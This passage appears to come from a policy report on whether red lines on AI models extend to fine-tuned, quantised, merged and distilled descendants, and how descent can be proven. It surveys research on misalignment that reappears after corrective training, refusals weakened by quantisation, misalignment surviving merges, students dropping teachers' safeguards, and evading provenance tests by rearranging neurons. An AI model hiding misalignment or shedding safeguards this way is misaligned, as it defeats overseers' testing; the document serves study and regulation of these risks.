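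Later training can also hide a behaviour without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines common remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing harmless examples into the training data and further fine-tuning on good behaviour. The treated models behaved well in standard tests but could become misaligned again when a prompt resembled the original harmful training data. If the insurance model's parent had such a problem, ordinary questions about claims might never reveal it.

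### Abilities that stay after further training

A model that refuses to answer a question may still have the knowledge to answer it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". On that account, fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over an ability. The ability seems to be gone, but a little relevant training brings it back.

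The evidence on heavier training is less direct. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compares two versions of Google's Gemma-3-12B: the base model, trained only to continue text, and the instruct model, trained further to act as an assistant. The further training raised the model's score for following instructions from 19 to 77 percent, its score on difficult mathematics problems from 16 to 56 percent, and its safety score on a test for toxic output from 43.2 to 86.4. But its score on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, rising from 56.2 to 56.4 percent.

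Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. Its toxicity safety score rose from 60.3 to 82.8, while its hazardous-knowledge score fell only from 60.8 to 58.4 percent. These figures show that extensive training for one purpose can leave a dangerous kind of knowledge almost untouched. They do not show that the knowledge would survive a determined attempt to remove it, and they do not measure practical skills such as self-copying.

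Even training meant to erase an ability, called *unlearning*, has had limited success. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the most tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Leaving the knowledge out from the start works better. In one experiment it cites, a model whose original training data contained no biohazard text was over ten times more resistant to learning biohazard capabilities later than models protected by other techniques. The developer of an original model can do this, but a firm that starts from weights that already contain the ability cannot.

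### Compute share as a measure of change

The AI Diffusion Rule measured fine-tuning as a share of the operations used to train the original model, and set a limit of 25 percent for approved data centres. A tiny fraction of that amount can change a model's behaviour. If each of the 6,000 coding tasks contained 500 fragments of text, one pass through them would cover 3 million fragments. For a model of any size originally trained on 15 trillion fragments, that is 0.00002 percent of the original training, less than a millionth of the 25 percent limit. Simple quantisation and merging need no training, so they count as no change on this measure.

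Further training that uses a large share of the original training compute does not prove that a model has lost an ability. A developer could spend 30 percent of the original operations teaching a model languages and law, and leave its ability to copy itself intact because nothing in the new data trained it away. Compute share measures how much work someone has done on a model, which may help a regulator decide whose work to inspect. But a treaty that released derived models from its controls above a certain share would do so whether or not the training had removed the forbidden ability, and so would reward developers just for using more compute.

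### Quantised copies

Most abilities should survive quantisation, and tests of general quality normally confirm this. Refusals survive less reliably. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues asked five linguists to rate Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 1,067 sensitive questions. The linguists rated 90.6 percent of the full-precision model's answers as safe, compared with 90.8 percent for one 4-bit copy and 78.8 percent for one 2-bit copy. Part of the fall at 2 bits came from garbled or repetitive answers, but the share of unsafe answers also rose from 7.4 to 13.5 percent.

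Copies of a model quantised to the same number of bits can differ in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format across six models. In seven of the eleven 4-bit copies made by two common methods, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a standard measure of quality stayed stable or improved. Another 4-bit format changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in all six models. Other AI models did the scoring, and the largest models tested had about 7 billion weights, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems.

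Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested how quantisation affects three small models. At 4 bits, one became more likely to continue a harmful reply, another complied with fewer requests designed to get round its safeguards, and the third showed no significant change. Quantising to 8 bits did not shift the overall rate of harmful compliance in any of them.

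Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors in the two affected models with random or shuffled errors of the same size, which on average produced almost no shift. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the effect. The pattern of the errors therefore mattered more than their size, so a regulator could not use the numerical distance between two files to infer the change in behaviour. Kaya concludes that each quantised copy needs its own comparison with the original.

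### Merges with an unwanted parent

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) directly tests whether one parent's unwanted property survives a merge. The researchers started with adapters trained on bad medical advice, which made Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B broadly misaligned. They merged each adapter with either a harmless one or one trained on risky financial advice, which had produced the same broad misalignment. The table gives the share of misalignment that remained after merging. For merges of two misaligned adapters, the share is relative to the weighted average of the parents' rates.

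| Coefficient a of the medical adapter | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, harmless partner | Qwen, misaligned partner | Llama, misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 45% | 91% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 19% | 83% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 5% | 96% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 95% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 96% | 91% |

When the medical adapter was mixed with a harmless one, broad misalignment had almost disappeared by the time the medical adapter made up half of the mixture (a = 0.5). When the other adapter had the same misalignment, most of it remained at every value of a. A regulator who knew only that a was 0.5 could not have told whether nearly all of the misalignment had survived or almost none.

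The adapter had been trained to give bad medical advice, and merging reduced that behaviour less than it reduced the broader misalignment. At a coefficient of 0.6, the Qwen merge kept 37 percent of the bad advice but only 10 percent of the broader misalignment. A developer who merged a suspicious model with a harmless one and tested only for general hostility might wrongly conclude that the merged model was safe.

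Zhou and Rodolà also tested merging on an ability that both parents largely lacked. Their models answered questions about another model's internal signals, and the test was whether they could recover a secret word that the other model was concealing. A model trained on two tasks together succeeded 23.7 percent of the time. The models trained on one task each never exceeded 9.5 percent, and merges of those two reached only 6.2 to 12.6 percent. This gives some reason to think that merging lawful parents will not easily create a forbidden ability, although the test covered only one unusual skill.

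These experiments merged only adapters and left the shared base weights unchanged. Merges of complete models could behave differently. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence on this by blending the base and instruct versions of the same model. For Gemma-3-12B, a blend of 90 percent instruct and 10 percent base scored 58.2 on toxicity safety, down from 86.4 for the instruct version alone. The 10 percent from the base model therefore removed about two-thirds of the safety gain from assistant training. The hazardous-knowledge score stayed between 56 and 59 percent at every mixture because both versions had that knowledge.

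### The merge coefficient as a content share

The coefficient looks like the content share that export law uses. It normally lies between 0 and 1, the parents' shares add up to 1, and a treaty could set a threshold at 0.10 or 0.25, as BIS does for American content by value. But the model's behaviour need not follow the coefficient, as a toy example shows.

Suppose a model performs a forbidden act whenever one internal score exceeds 1, and a single weight sets that score. The weight is 2.0 in the forbidden parent model.

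| Weight in the other parent | Coefficient a of the forbidden parent | Score in the merge | Forbidden act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.01 | Yes |
| −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | No |

In the third row, the other parent scores only 0.9, so it never performs the act on its own, but a 10 percent contribution from the forbidden parent pushes the merge over the limit. In the last row, the forbidden parent contributes 70 percent of the merge, but the other parent counteracts it. A 25 percent threshold would therefore release the dangerous model in the third row and bind the harmless one in the last.

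Real models have billions of weights and give varied answers, so their behaviour changes more gradually, but experiments show the same dependence on the merge partner. Zhou and Rodolà normally scaled the two adapters to equal strength. When they merged them at their natural strengths, one harmless adapter with a 10 percent share removed both the broad misalignment and the bad advice, even though the misaligned adapter had the other 90 percent.

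Counting the surviving weights would not fix this, because two adapters that keep the same number of weights can behave differently. Zhou and Rodolà removed three-quarters of the weights in the misaligned Qwen adapter. Keeping the largest quarter preserved 74 percent of the broad misalignment, while keeping a random quarter preserved none. The merging method also matters. With the misaligned Qwen adapter at 0.9, a plain average kept 85 percent of the broad misalignment in one comparison, while a method designed to reduce conflicts between parents kept 48 percent.

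A model's coefficient in a merge can also be negative, in which case it is not a share of the result. This happens when a developer subtracts one model's learned change from another to suppress an unwanted trait, a method that *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes for removing bias. The developer could not have made the merge without the subtracted model, but a rule that counted only positive shares would ignore it. A rule based on whether anyone had used the forbidden weights would count it in full.

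A recorded coefficient would still be somewhat useful, because it is easier to state than a price for free software, and a very low one could identify merges where testing is less urgent. But only testing the finished model could show whether the property had survived.

### Which existing tests each operation would meet

If states treated weights as controlled content, most existing tests for derived items would cover all three operations, with merging the least certain.

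| Existing test | Fine-tuned model | Quantised model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporated content above a share of value | Meets it if the original makes up enough of the price | Meets it, since almost nothing else is in the file | Depends on how states value each parent |
| Technology "drawn from" or mixed with controlled technology, above the same share | As above | As above | As above |
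| Engine-technology wording, with no threshold | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it, however small the contribution |
| See-through rule for military items | Meets it, most clearly with a separate adapter | Probably meets it | Unclear unless the text says that any contribution counts |
| Direct product of controlled technology | Meets it in the first generation | Meets it in the first generation | Meets it if the developer merged the controlled weights themselves |
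| BIS's repealed note on modified weights | Named in the note | Named in the note | Probably covered by "other techniques" |

Quantisation is the easiest case. Someone who only rounds the weights adds no foreign material, so BIS's reasoning about the machines that Applied Materials finished in South Korea would probably apply. Under that reasoning, the quantised model would still be the original item.

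The value test works poorly for fine-tuned models. If the Singapore firm paid $20,000 for a copy of the weights and sold the insurance model for $100,000, the original's share would be 20 percent, below BIS's general threshold of 25 percent, even though every weight in the insurance model began as a weight in the original. The firm's specialist data and reputation would have raised the price without removing anything from the original.

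The second incorporation principle could create another gap for merged models. If a French company bought the insurance model as a finished product and merged it into its own model, a regulator who extended that principle to weights would stop counting the Californian content. Under the wording for engine technology, that content would still count, even if the insurance model had supplied only 1 percent of the merge and none of the merged model's behaviour.

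## What carries over through distillation

The Brazilian firm's model contains none of the original's weights, so anything it inherited came through the half a million answers the firm collected. A student model can learn a great deal from a teacher's answers, but it mainly learns what they show. If the teacher has an ability its answers never show, the student may not acquire it, depending on the weights the student starts with.

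### Training on the teacher's probabilities

A language model converts scores into probabilities for the next fragment of text. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that these probabilities carry more information than the right answer alone. If two options have high probabilities, a student model that sees both probabilities learns that the options are close alternatives.

A trained model often gives one fragment nearly all the probability, which hides the alternatives. The method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) evens out the probabilities during training with a number called the *temperature*, T:

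pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the score of fragment k, and the sum runs over all the fragments. With only three possible fragments, a teacher might produce these scores after the words "The claim was":

| Next fragment | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| denied | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| filed | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% |

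Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss. *In Teacher We Trust* (2016) gives it as a sum of two terms. With the scaling from the 2015 paper, it is:

Loss = T² × H(teacher, student) + λ × H(correct text, student)

H is the cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ ln qₖ, where p is the target probability and q is the student's. The first term compares the student with the teacher, both at temperature T. The second term compares the student with the correct text, and λ sets how much this term counts. Raising T weakens the first term's effect on the model's weights, and multiplying that term by T² compensates for this.

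If a student gives the three fragments probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 percent at T = 2, its cross-entropy with the teacher is 0.88. The student reaches the lowest possible value, 0.83, when it matches the teacher exactly.

The teacher's weights do not appear in the loss. The developer needs only the teacher's outputs, so the student can start from random weights. *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020), a review of the field, notes that distillation can shrink a network regardless of structural differences between the teacher and student. A student with 8 billion weights may therefore have no weight that corresponds to any of its teacher's trillion weights.

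### Training on text alone

The Brazilian firm had only the teacher's text, but the loss still works if the developer treats the teacher as having given each fragment it wrote a probability of 100 percent. If the teacher wrote "approved" and the student gave that word a probability of 60 percent, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Developers use the same loss for ordinary fine-tuning, so mathematically the firm trained its model in the usual way, on text that came from another model.

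One answer reveals much less than a full set of probabilities, but the firm can estimate those probabilities from many answers. If it asked the teacher the same question 1,000 times, about 867 answers would be "approved" and about 117 would be "denied".

The teacher's written reasoning is especially useful because it shows the student the steps towards an answer. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes developers collecting these intermediate steps along with the answers. According to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic has made this harder by preventing customers from modifying a conversation's history.

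### What DeepSeek's students learned

In a well-known example of distillation, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large model to solve difficult problems, then used it to train several smaller models, which the company published (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

The large model gained its ability through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards correct final answers and training makes successful approaches more likely. An early version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on a 2024 American mathematics competition. This took 10,400 training steps with 512 attempted solutions each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

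The students learned from the larger model's reasoning, so they did not have to repeat this trial and error. DeepSeek reports that the students reasoned better than the original instruction-tuned versions of the same models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) adds that two students outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning. Distillation also worked better than applying the same reinforcement learning directly to a small model. A student can therefore gain an ability that its developer would have found harder to produce without the teacher.

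One of these students, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, has a complicated lineage because it derives from both Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models. According to *ChatAD* (2026), it is built on Alibaba's Qwen and keeps Qwen's language skills, but its reasoning comes from larger models through distillation. A red line covering Qwen could apply to this student because its weights derive from Qwen's, while one covering R1 could apply only because DeepSeek trained the student on data from R1.

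Distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. IAPS notes that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with a student's earlier training and do not always improve the student.

Safeguards may be among the things a student model fails to learn from its teacher. The teacher's outputs include refusals only when someone sends requests that it refuses. If the Brazilian firm sent half a million ordinary questions, the student's training data would contain few refusals, and the student could answer dangerous requests that the teacher would decline.

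### An ability that stayed behind

Because unlearning rarely lasts, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether distillation could leave an unwanted ability behind.

Researchers trained a small model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English text and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, and did the same with a new model that started from random weights. Both of these models ended up with outputs almost identical to the English-only model's.

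The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The one that had started as the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly. The student with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. A similar experiment with multiplication and division instead of Korean had the same result.

An inspector who tested only the outputs could not have told the two students apart. The hidden ability was in the starting weights, and training to match another model's outputs did not erase it.

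Lee and colleagues also tried a more practical version. They used three existing methods to suppress the unwanted ability in a teacher, then distilled that teacher into a student that started with random weights. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted material. The benefit was smaller when the suppression had worked badly. In the arithmetic test, the teacher was supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. The weakest method left it with 62 percent accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8 percent on the others, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for the best method.

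Random starting weights make this expensive, because the student has to learn everything again. The researchers therefore also tested a compromise, in which they damaged a copy of the teacher and repaired it by distillation:

new weight = (1 − α) × teacher's weight + α × β × random number

The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, and β, which sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0.6, a weight of 0.1372 shrinks to 0.0549 before the noise is added. More damage requires more retraining but makes the ability harder to recover. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

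Most of these experiments used very small models and tried to remove abilities that are easy to separate from others, although the method also helped on a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The results also depended on suppressing the ability in the teacher first. If the Californian original had given answers containing working instructions for copying itself, the Brazilian student could have learned from them.

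For a red line, the student's starting point therefore matters as much as its teacher. If the Brazilian firm started with random weights and the original never displayed self-copying, distillation from the original is only weak evidence that the student can copy itself. A student built from a damaged copy of the original deserves more suspicion, even if the two students behave identically.

### Why the export tests fit a student awkwardly

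Under the technology route of the foreign direct product rule, a student model would be covered only if it were the immediate product of either the teacher's weights or its answers. The weights are two steps away from the student, because they produce the answers that train it.

The student is trained directly on the answers, but most of them are not technology in the EAR's sense. A letter about a flood claim, for example, does not explain how to make anything. A regulator could argue that half a million such letters together do, because a developer can use them to train a model. IAPS suggests similarly that a model's capabilities might qualify as a trade secret when somebody extracts them in aggregate, but acknowledges that this would be a novel interpretation. The regulator's argument may also be too broad, since it would make any large private collection of text, such as a newspaper's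 unpublished archive, count as technology for making a model.

Publication creates another gap. If the original model's customers posted its answers on open websites, a developer could train a student model on those pages without using anything the EAR normally controls.

The rule can also reach an item through the plant that made it, but this route does not fit much better. The original model is a little like a machine that the Brazilian firm needs for production, except that it is in California and the rule concerns plants outside the United States. The comparison would be closer if the Singapore firm used its own copy of the original model to write training material for a student model.

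A content test would usually not cover the student model either, since the firm does not ship the teacher's answers with it. At most, the student may repeat a few of them word for word. Even if a regulator counted all the answers as controlled content, they would be worth little. Half a million answers of 1,000 tokens each, at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, would cost $5,000. If the firm sold its model for $100,000, the answers would make up 5 percent of its value, below both of BIS's usual thresholds.

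The wording on foreign technology "drawn from" American technology is more promising, because it does not require the original to be inside the new item. But the Brazilian firm never saw the weights, unlike an engineer who draws on American blueprints. It is more like a company that buys an American pump, measures its performance and designs one that performs the same way. One could argue either that the new design is "drawn from" the American drawings or that it is drawn only from the pump's behaviour. The engine-technology rule also covers technology that somebody has "used" or "consulted", which is closer to what a paying customer does with a model.

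These questions have been largely hypothetical in the United States since BIS removed its control on model weights in November. A treaty could avoid them by referring directly to models trained on a forbidden model's outputs.

### The accusations of 2026

American developers and officials do not rely on any of these export tests when they object to distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence that Chinese companies were systematically using distillation to copy their models' abilities. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 22 July that a senior White House official had accused Moonshot AI of covertly using Fable to build its Kimi K3 model.

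In September, the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published claims naming six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

| Company | Alleged period | Some of the American models named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 |
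| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Opus |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Gemini 3 Pro |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 |

The agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of text fragments through millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say the companies got around geographic restrictions through proxies known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

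Much of this is assertion. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI list models and skills, such as mathematics and legal work, but include no account records, sample questions or comparisons of answers. The agencies may have chosen not to publish such evidence.

Some details are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they do not say so. Their list for Moonshot AI includes GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI published that model's weights openly, so distilling it hardly counts as extracting a secret.

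Anthropic, in figures quoted by IAPS, identified over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, some 20,000 of which were linked to a single proxy network. That is 32 times as many exchanges as the Brazilian firm collected. A developer can tell from its logs that somebody gathered answers on this scale, but it cannot tell from the logs alone whether a particular model was trained on those answers or how much that training improved it.

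Reuters found evidence of training as well as access. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, according to The Straits Times. The documents describe researchers using American models to produce answers and code, and companies building software to automate the process. They also show the Chinese government encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. They establish that distillation is widespread in China, but do not prove each of the agencies' claims about the six companies.

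At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials warned their Chinese counterparts that some distillation could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official. On 23 July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Four days later, the state-run newspaper China Daily ran the headline *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

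### The House bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on 15 April 2026. The introduced text defines a *model extraction attack* as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying used to extract them must also bypass access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit training on the model's outputs.

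Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing, from coordinated accounts, or from a match with another model's development schedule. Training that complies with the owner's terms, or that the owner has expressly authorised, would not be an attack.

The bill would give the Secretary of State 180 days to assess which foreign entities had attacked American models. The Secretary would then publish a list of the attackers. BIS and other agencies would vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, which would cut them off from most American technology. The vote would cover only attacks after the first assessment, so the campaigns the agencies described in September would not trigger it. The President could separately freeze the property of any company identified in the assessments.

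These penalties apply to companies, not to the student models. An Entity List designation restricts what others may supply to a company, but it does not stop anyone from running or copying a model the company has already published. The bill also would not require anyone to test or withdraw a student model.

It covers more than China and Russia, however, because any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack counts as an "entity of concern". If the Californian developer's terms prohibited training on its answers, the Brazilian firm could face sanctions.

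### What had taken effect by December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. The Lobby News, a bill tracker, counted 21 cosponsors, all but two of them Republicans. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the government to pass it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

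*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that late November's negotiations over attaching technology controls to the annual defence bill concerned chips. In October, two representatives had introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them. The bill went to a House committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

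The threatened sanctions do not appear to have followed either. Zhou reported in mid-October that the United States had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. On 23 November, Lau and colleagues described the addition of seven Southeast Asian companies, none of them among the six the agencies had named. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025, but that the government held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

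Developers' own defences seem to have had more effect. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The November rule on remote access to advanced chips could delay the model further. Large-scale distillation still needs considerable computing power, so chip controls can limit it without proof of which teacher model a company used.

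### Theft or ordinary practice

Supporters of government action argue that American developers alone cannot deter foreign companies. IAPS reasons that the accused firms knew they were breaking the terms of service and continued because the expected consequences were trivial compared with what they gained. MiniMax redirected its campaign to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Proxy services have a financial reason to help, since they earn more when they sell more access. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that companies can get around the controls on AI chips by distilling American models instead of training their own, and that the House bill would also close this loophole.

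Distillation is not illegal in itself and is also common outside China. The three agencies call it a legitimate and useful technique. American developers tolerate it for smaller, less advanced systems but object when someone uses it to copy a leading model without permission, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Johnson calls the question of who ultimately owns the data in AI systems fraught.

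The case for punishing fraudulent access is much stronger than the case for treating every resulting model as stolen. Using thousands of false accounts is deceptive whatever the customer does with the answers, and a government can punish the deception without deciding who owns the answers. Treating the student model as stolen would also require proof that the customer trained it on those answers, and a legal theory that even supporters of sanctions call novel.

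A red line should apply whether or not the original model's owner permitted the distillation. Under H.R. 8283, the Brazilian firm would be compliant if the Californian developer had sold it a licence to train on the original model's answers, but the student model could still learn to copy itself.

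## How one model can be shown to descend from another

A red line that covered derived models would be hard to enforce without proof of descent. A firm that could lose its product has good reason to claim that it trained the model itself, and a file of weights has no reliable label of origin. An inspector can compare the two models' weights, compare their answers, or look for marks that the original's developer planted. The choice depends partly on what the inspector can access. The Singapore firm might have to hand over its file, but a company that sells access only over the internet may just let the inspector send questions.

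Any test for descent will miss some descendants and flag some unrelated models. Its *true positive rate* is the share of real descendants it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of unrelated models it flags. Researchers often report a *p-value*, the probability of finding a similarity at least as strong between two unrelated models. An inspector who alleges descent whenever the p-value is below 0.01 will wrongly accuse the owners of about 1 percent of unrelated models.

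### False accusations across 100,000 models

Suppose inspectors test all 100,000 models on a download site, of which 200 descend from the Californian original. Their test correctly flags 90 percent of the descendants and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other models.

| Group | Models | Share flagged | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Unrelated models | 99,800 | 1% | 998 |

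Only 15 percent of the 1,178 flagged models are descendants. If the inspectors accused every owner, they would be wrong 998 times.

Inspectors would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 to expect fewer than one false accusation. If they checked each model against 20 forbidden originals, they could make up to 20 times as many false accusations. A 1 percent rate is much less of a problem when inspectors test a single firm they already suspect for other reasons.

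### Comparing two sets of weights

The strongest tests need the weight files of both models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for testing whether two models started from separate random weights. The method relies on the order of the neurons, which a fine-tuned model normally shares with its parent but not with a model trained separately.

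The researchers take one layer from each model and pair up the neurons so that the partners are as similar as possible overall. They then calculate a rank correlation, r, which measures how closely the partners' positions agree:

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of neurons and d is the difference in position between a neuron and its partner. With five neurons, two possible results are:

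| Positions of the partners of neurons 1 to 5 | Σd² | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 | 22 | −0.1 |

Five of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so unrelated models would produce one about 4 percent of the time. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and the researchers combine the results from all layers, so the p-value for a related pair can be almost zero.

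Zhu and colleagues tried this test on the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models with the same layout, and found extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. They prove that the false positive rate equals the threshold the inspector chooses, as long as one of the two models was trained in an ordinary way. A developer that knows how it trained its own model can therefore rely on the result without trusting the other party.

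The method still worked on Llemma, which descends from Meta's Llama 2 through an intermediate model. Between Llama 2 and Llemma, developers added training on a total of 750 billion fragments of text. That is 37.5 percent of the amount used to train Llama 2, well above the AI Diffusion Rule's 25 percent limit on fine-tuning. A model can therefore keep clear evidence of its origin even after that much new training.

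An owner can defeat the basic test by rearranging the neurons, which can be done without changing any of the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that pairs the neurons twice, using two different internal signals, and checks whether the pairings agree. Rearranging the neurons affects both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't change whether they agree. This version has no proven error rate, but it separated the 69 related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated ones. It also works on models with different layouts. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which of Llama 3.1-8B's layers Meta had cut down to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

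However, a small p-value does not show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. Suppose two firms fine-tuned the same lawful model and only one introduced self-copying. The test would correctly show that their models are related, but the other firm's model would not descend from the forbidden one.

The test also does not cover distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a student model with its own random starting weights as independent of its teacher, so the test would treat the Brazilian firm's model as independent.

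### Comparing answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for descent that requires only the ability to query the models. The researchers give the suspected descendant and its supposed parent the same short, random pieces of text and count how often both choose the same next word or word fragment. Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the researchers measure how often the suspect agrees with *control models* that are not its parents. They conclude that the suspect is a descendant only if it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with every control.

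Suppose the insurance model agrees with the Californian original on 50 percent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 35 percent. By a standard test, the gap is almost 12 standard errors, which is overwhelming evidence. If the model agreed with the original on only 37 percent, the gap would be about 1.6 standard errors, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

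The researchers tested over 600 public models with up to 4 billion weights each. They found 80 to 90 percent of the real descendants, and 90 to 95 percent of the models they identified as descendants really were. The second figure, the test's *precision*, depends on the share of tested models that are descendants. In the larger of the two collections, 383 of the 531 models were descendants. The precision would probably be much lower on a site where only one model in 500 was a descendant.

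Some errors came from the choice of controls. Precision in the larger collection fell below 10 percent when the researchers used only four random controls. Two medical models can also give similar answers because they learned from similar textbooks, so a suspected medical model needs to be compared with other medical models. Collecting more answers did not solve this, because it helped the researchers find more descendants but also picked up weak similarities between unrelated models.

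The method assumes that the suspect model's owner is not trying to evade it. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test that needs only text from the suspect model, makes the same assumption. This assumption is reasonable for a company checking its own products for faulty models, but less so for a treaty inspector.

### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) also query the suspect model in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, but their evidence is harder to explain as coincidence. Developers normally shuffle their training data, and a model predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. If a passage about beekeeping came near the end of the original model's training, the original's descendants should predict that passage a little better than they otherwise would.

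The original model's developer takes a sample of passages from its training log and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. It then calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the order of the passages in the log. An unrelated model should show no correlation, even if its developer trained it on the same passages in a different order.

The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it convincing. A correlation of 0.01 across a million passages is about ten standard errors from zero. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, and obtained p-values of roughly 1 in 100 million or less for all but six. At that threshold, inspectors testing 100,000 unrelated models would expect about 0.001 false accusations. In the three weakest cases, the fine-tuning that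 obscured the models' origin had also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text.

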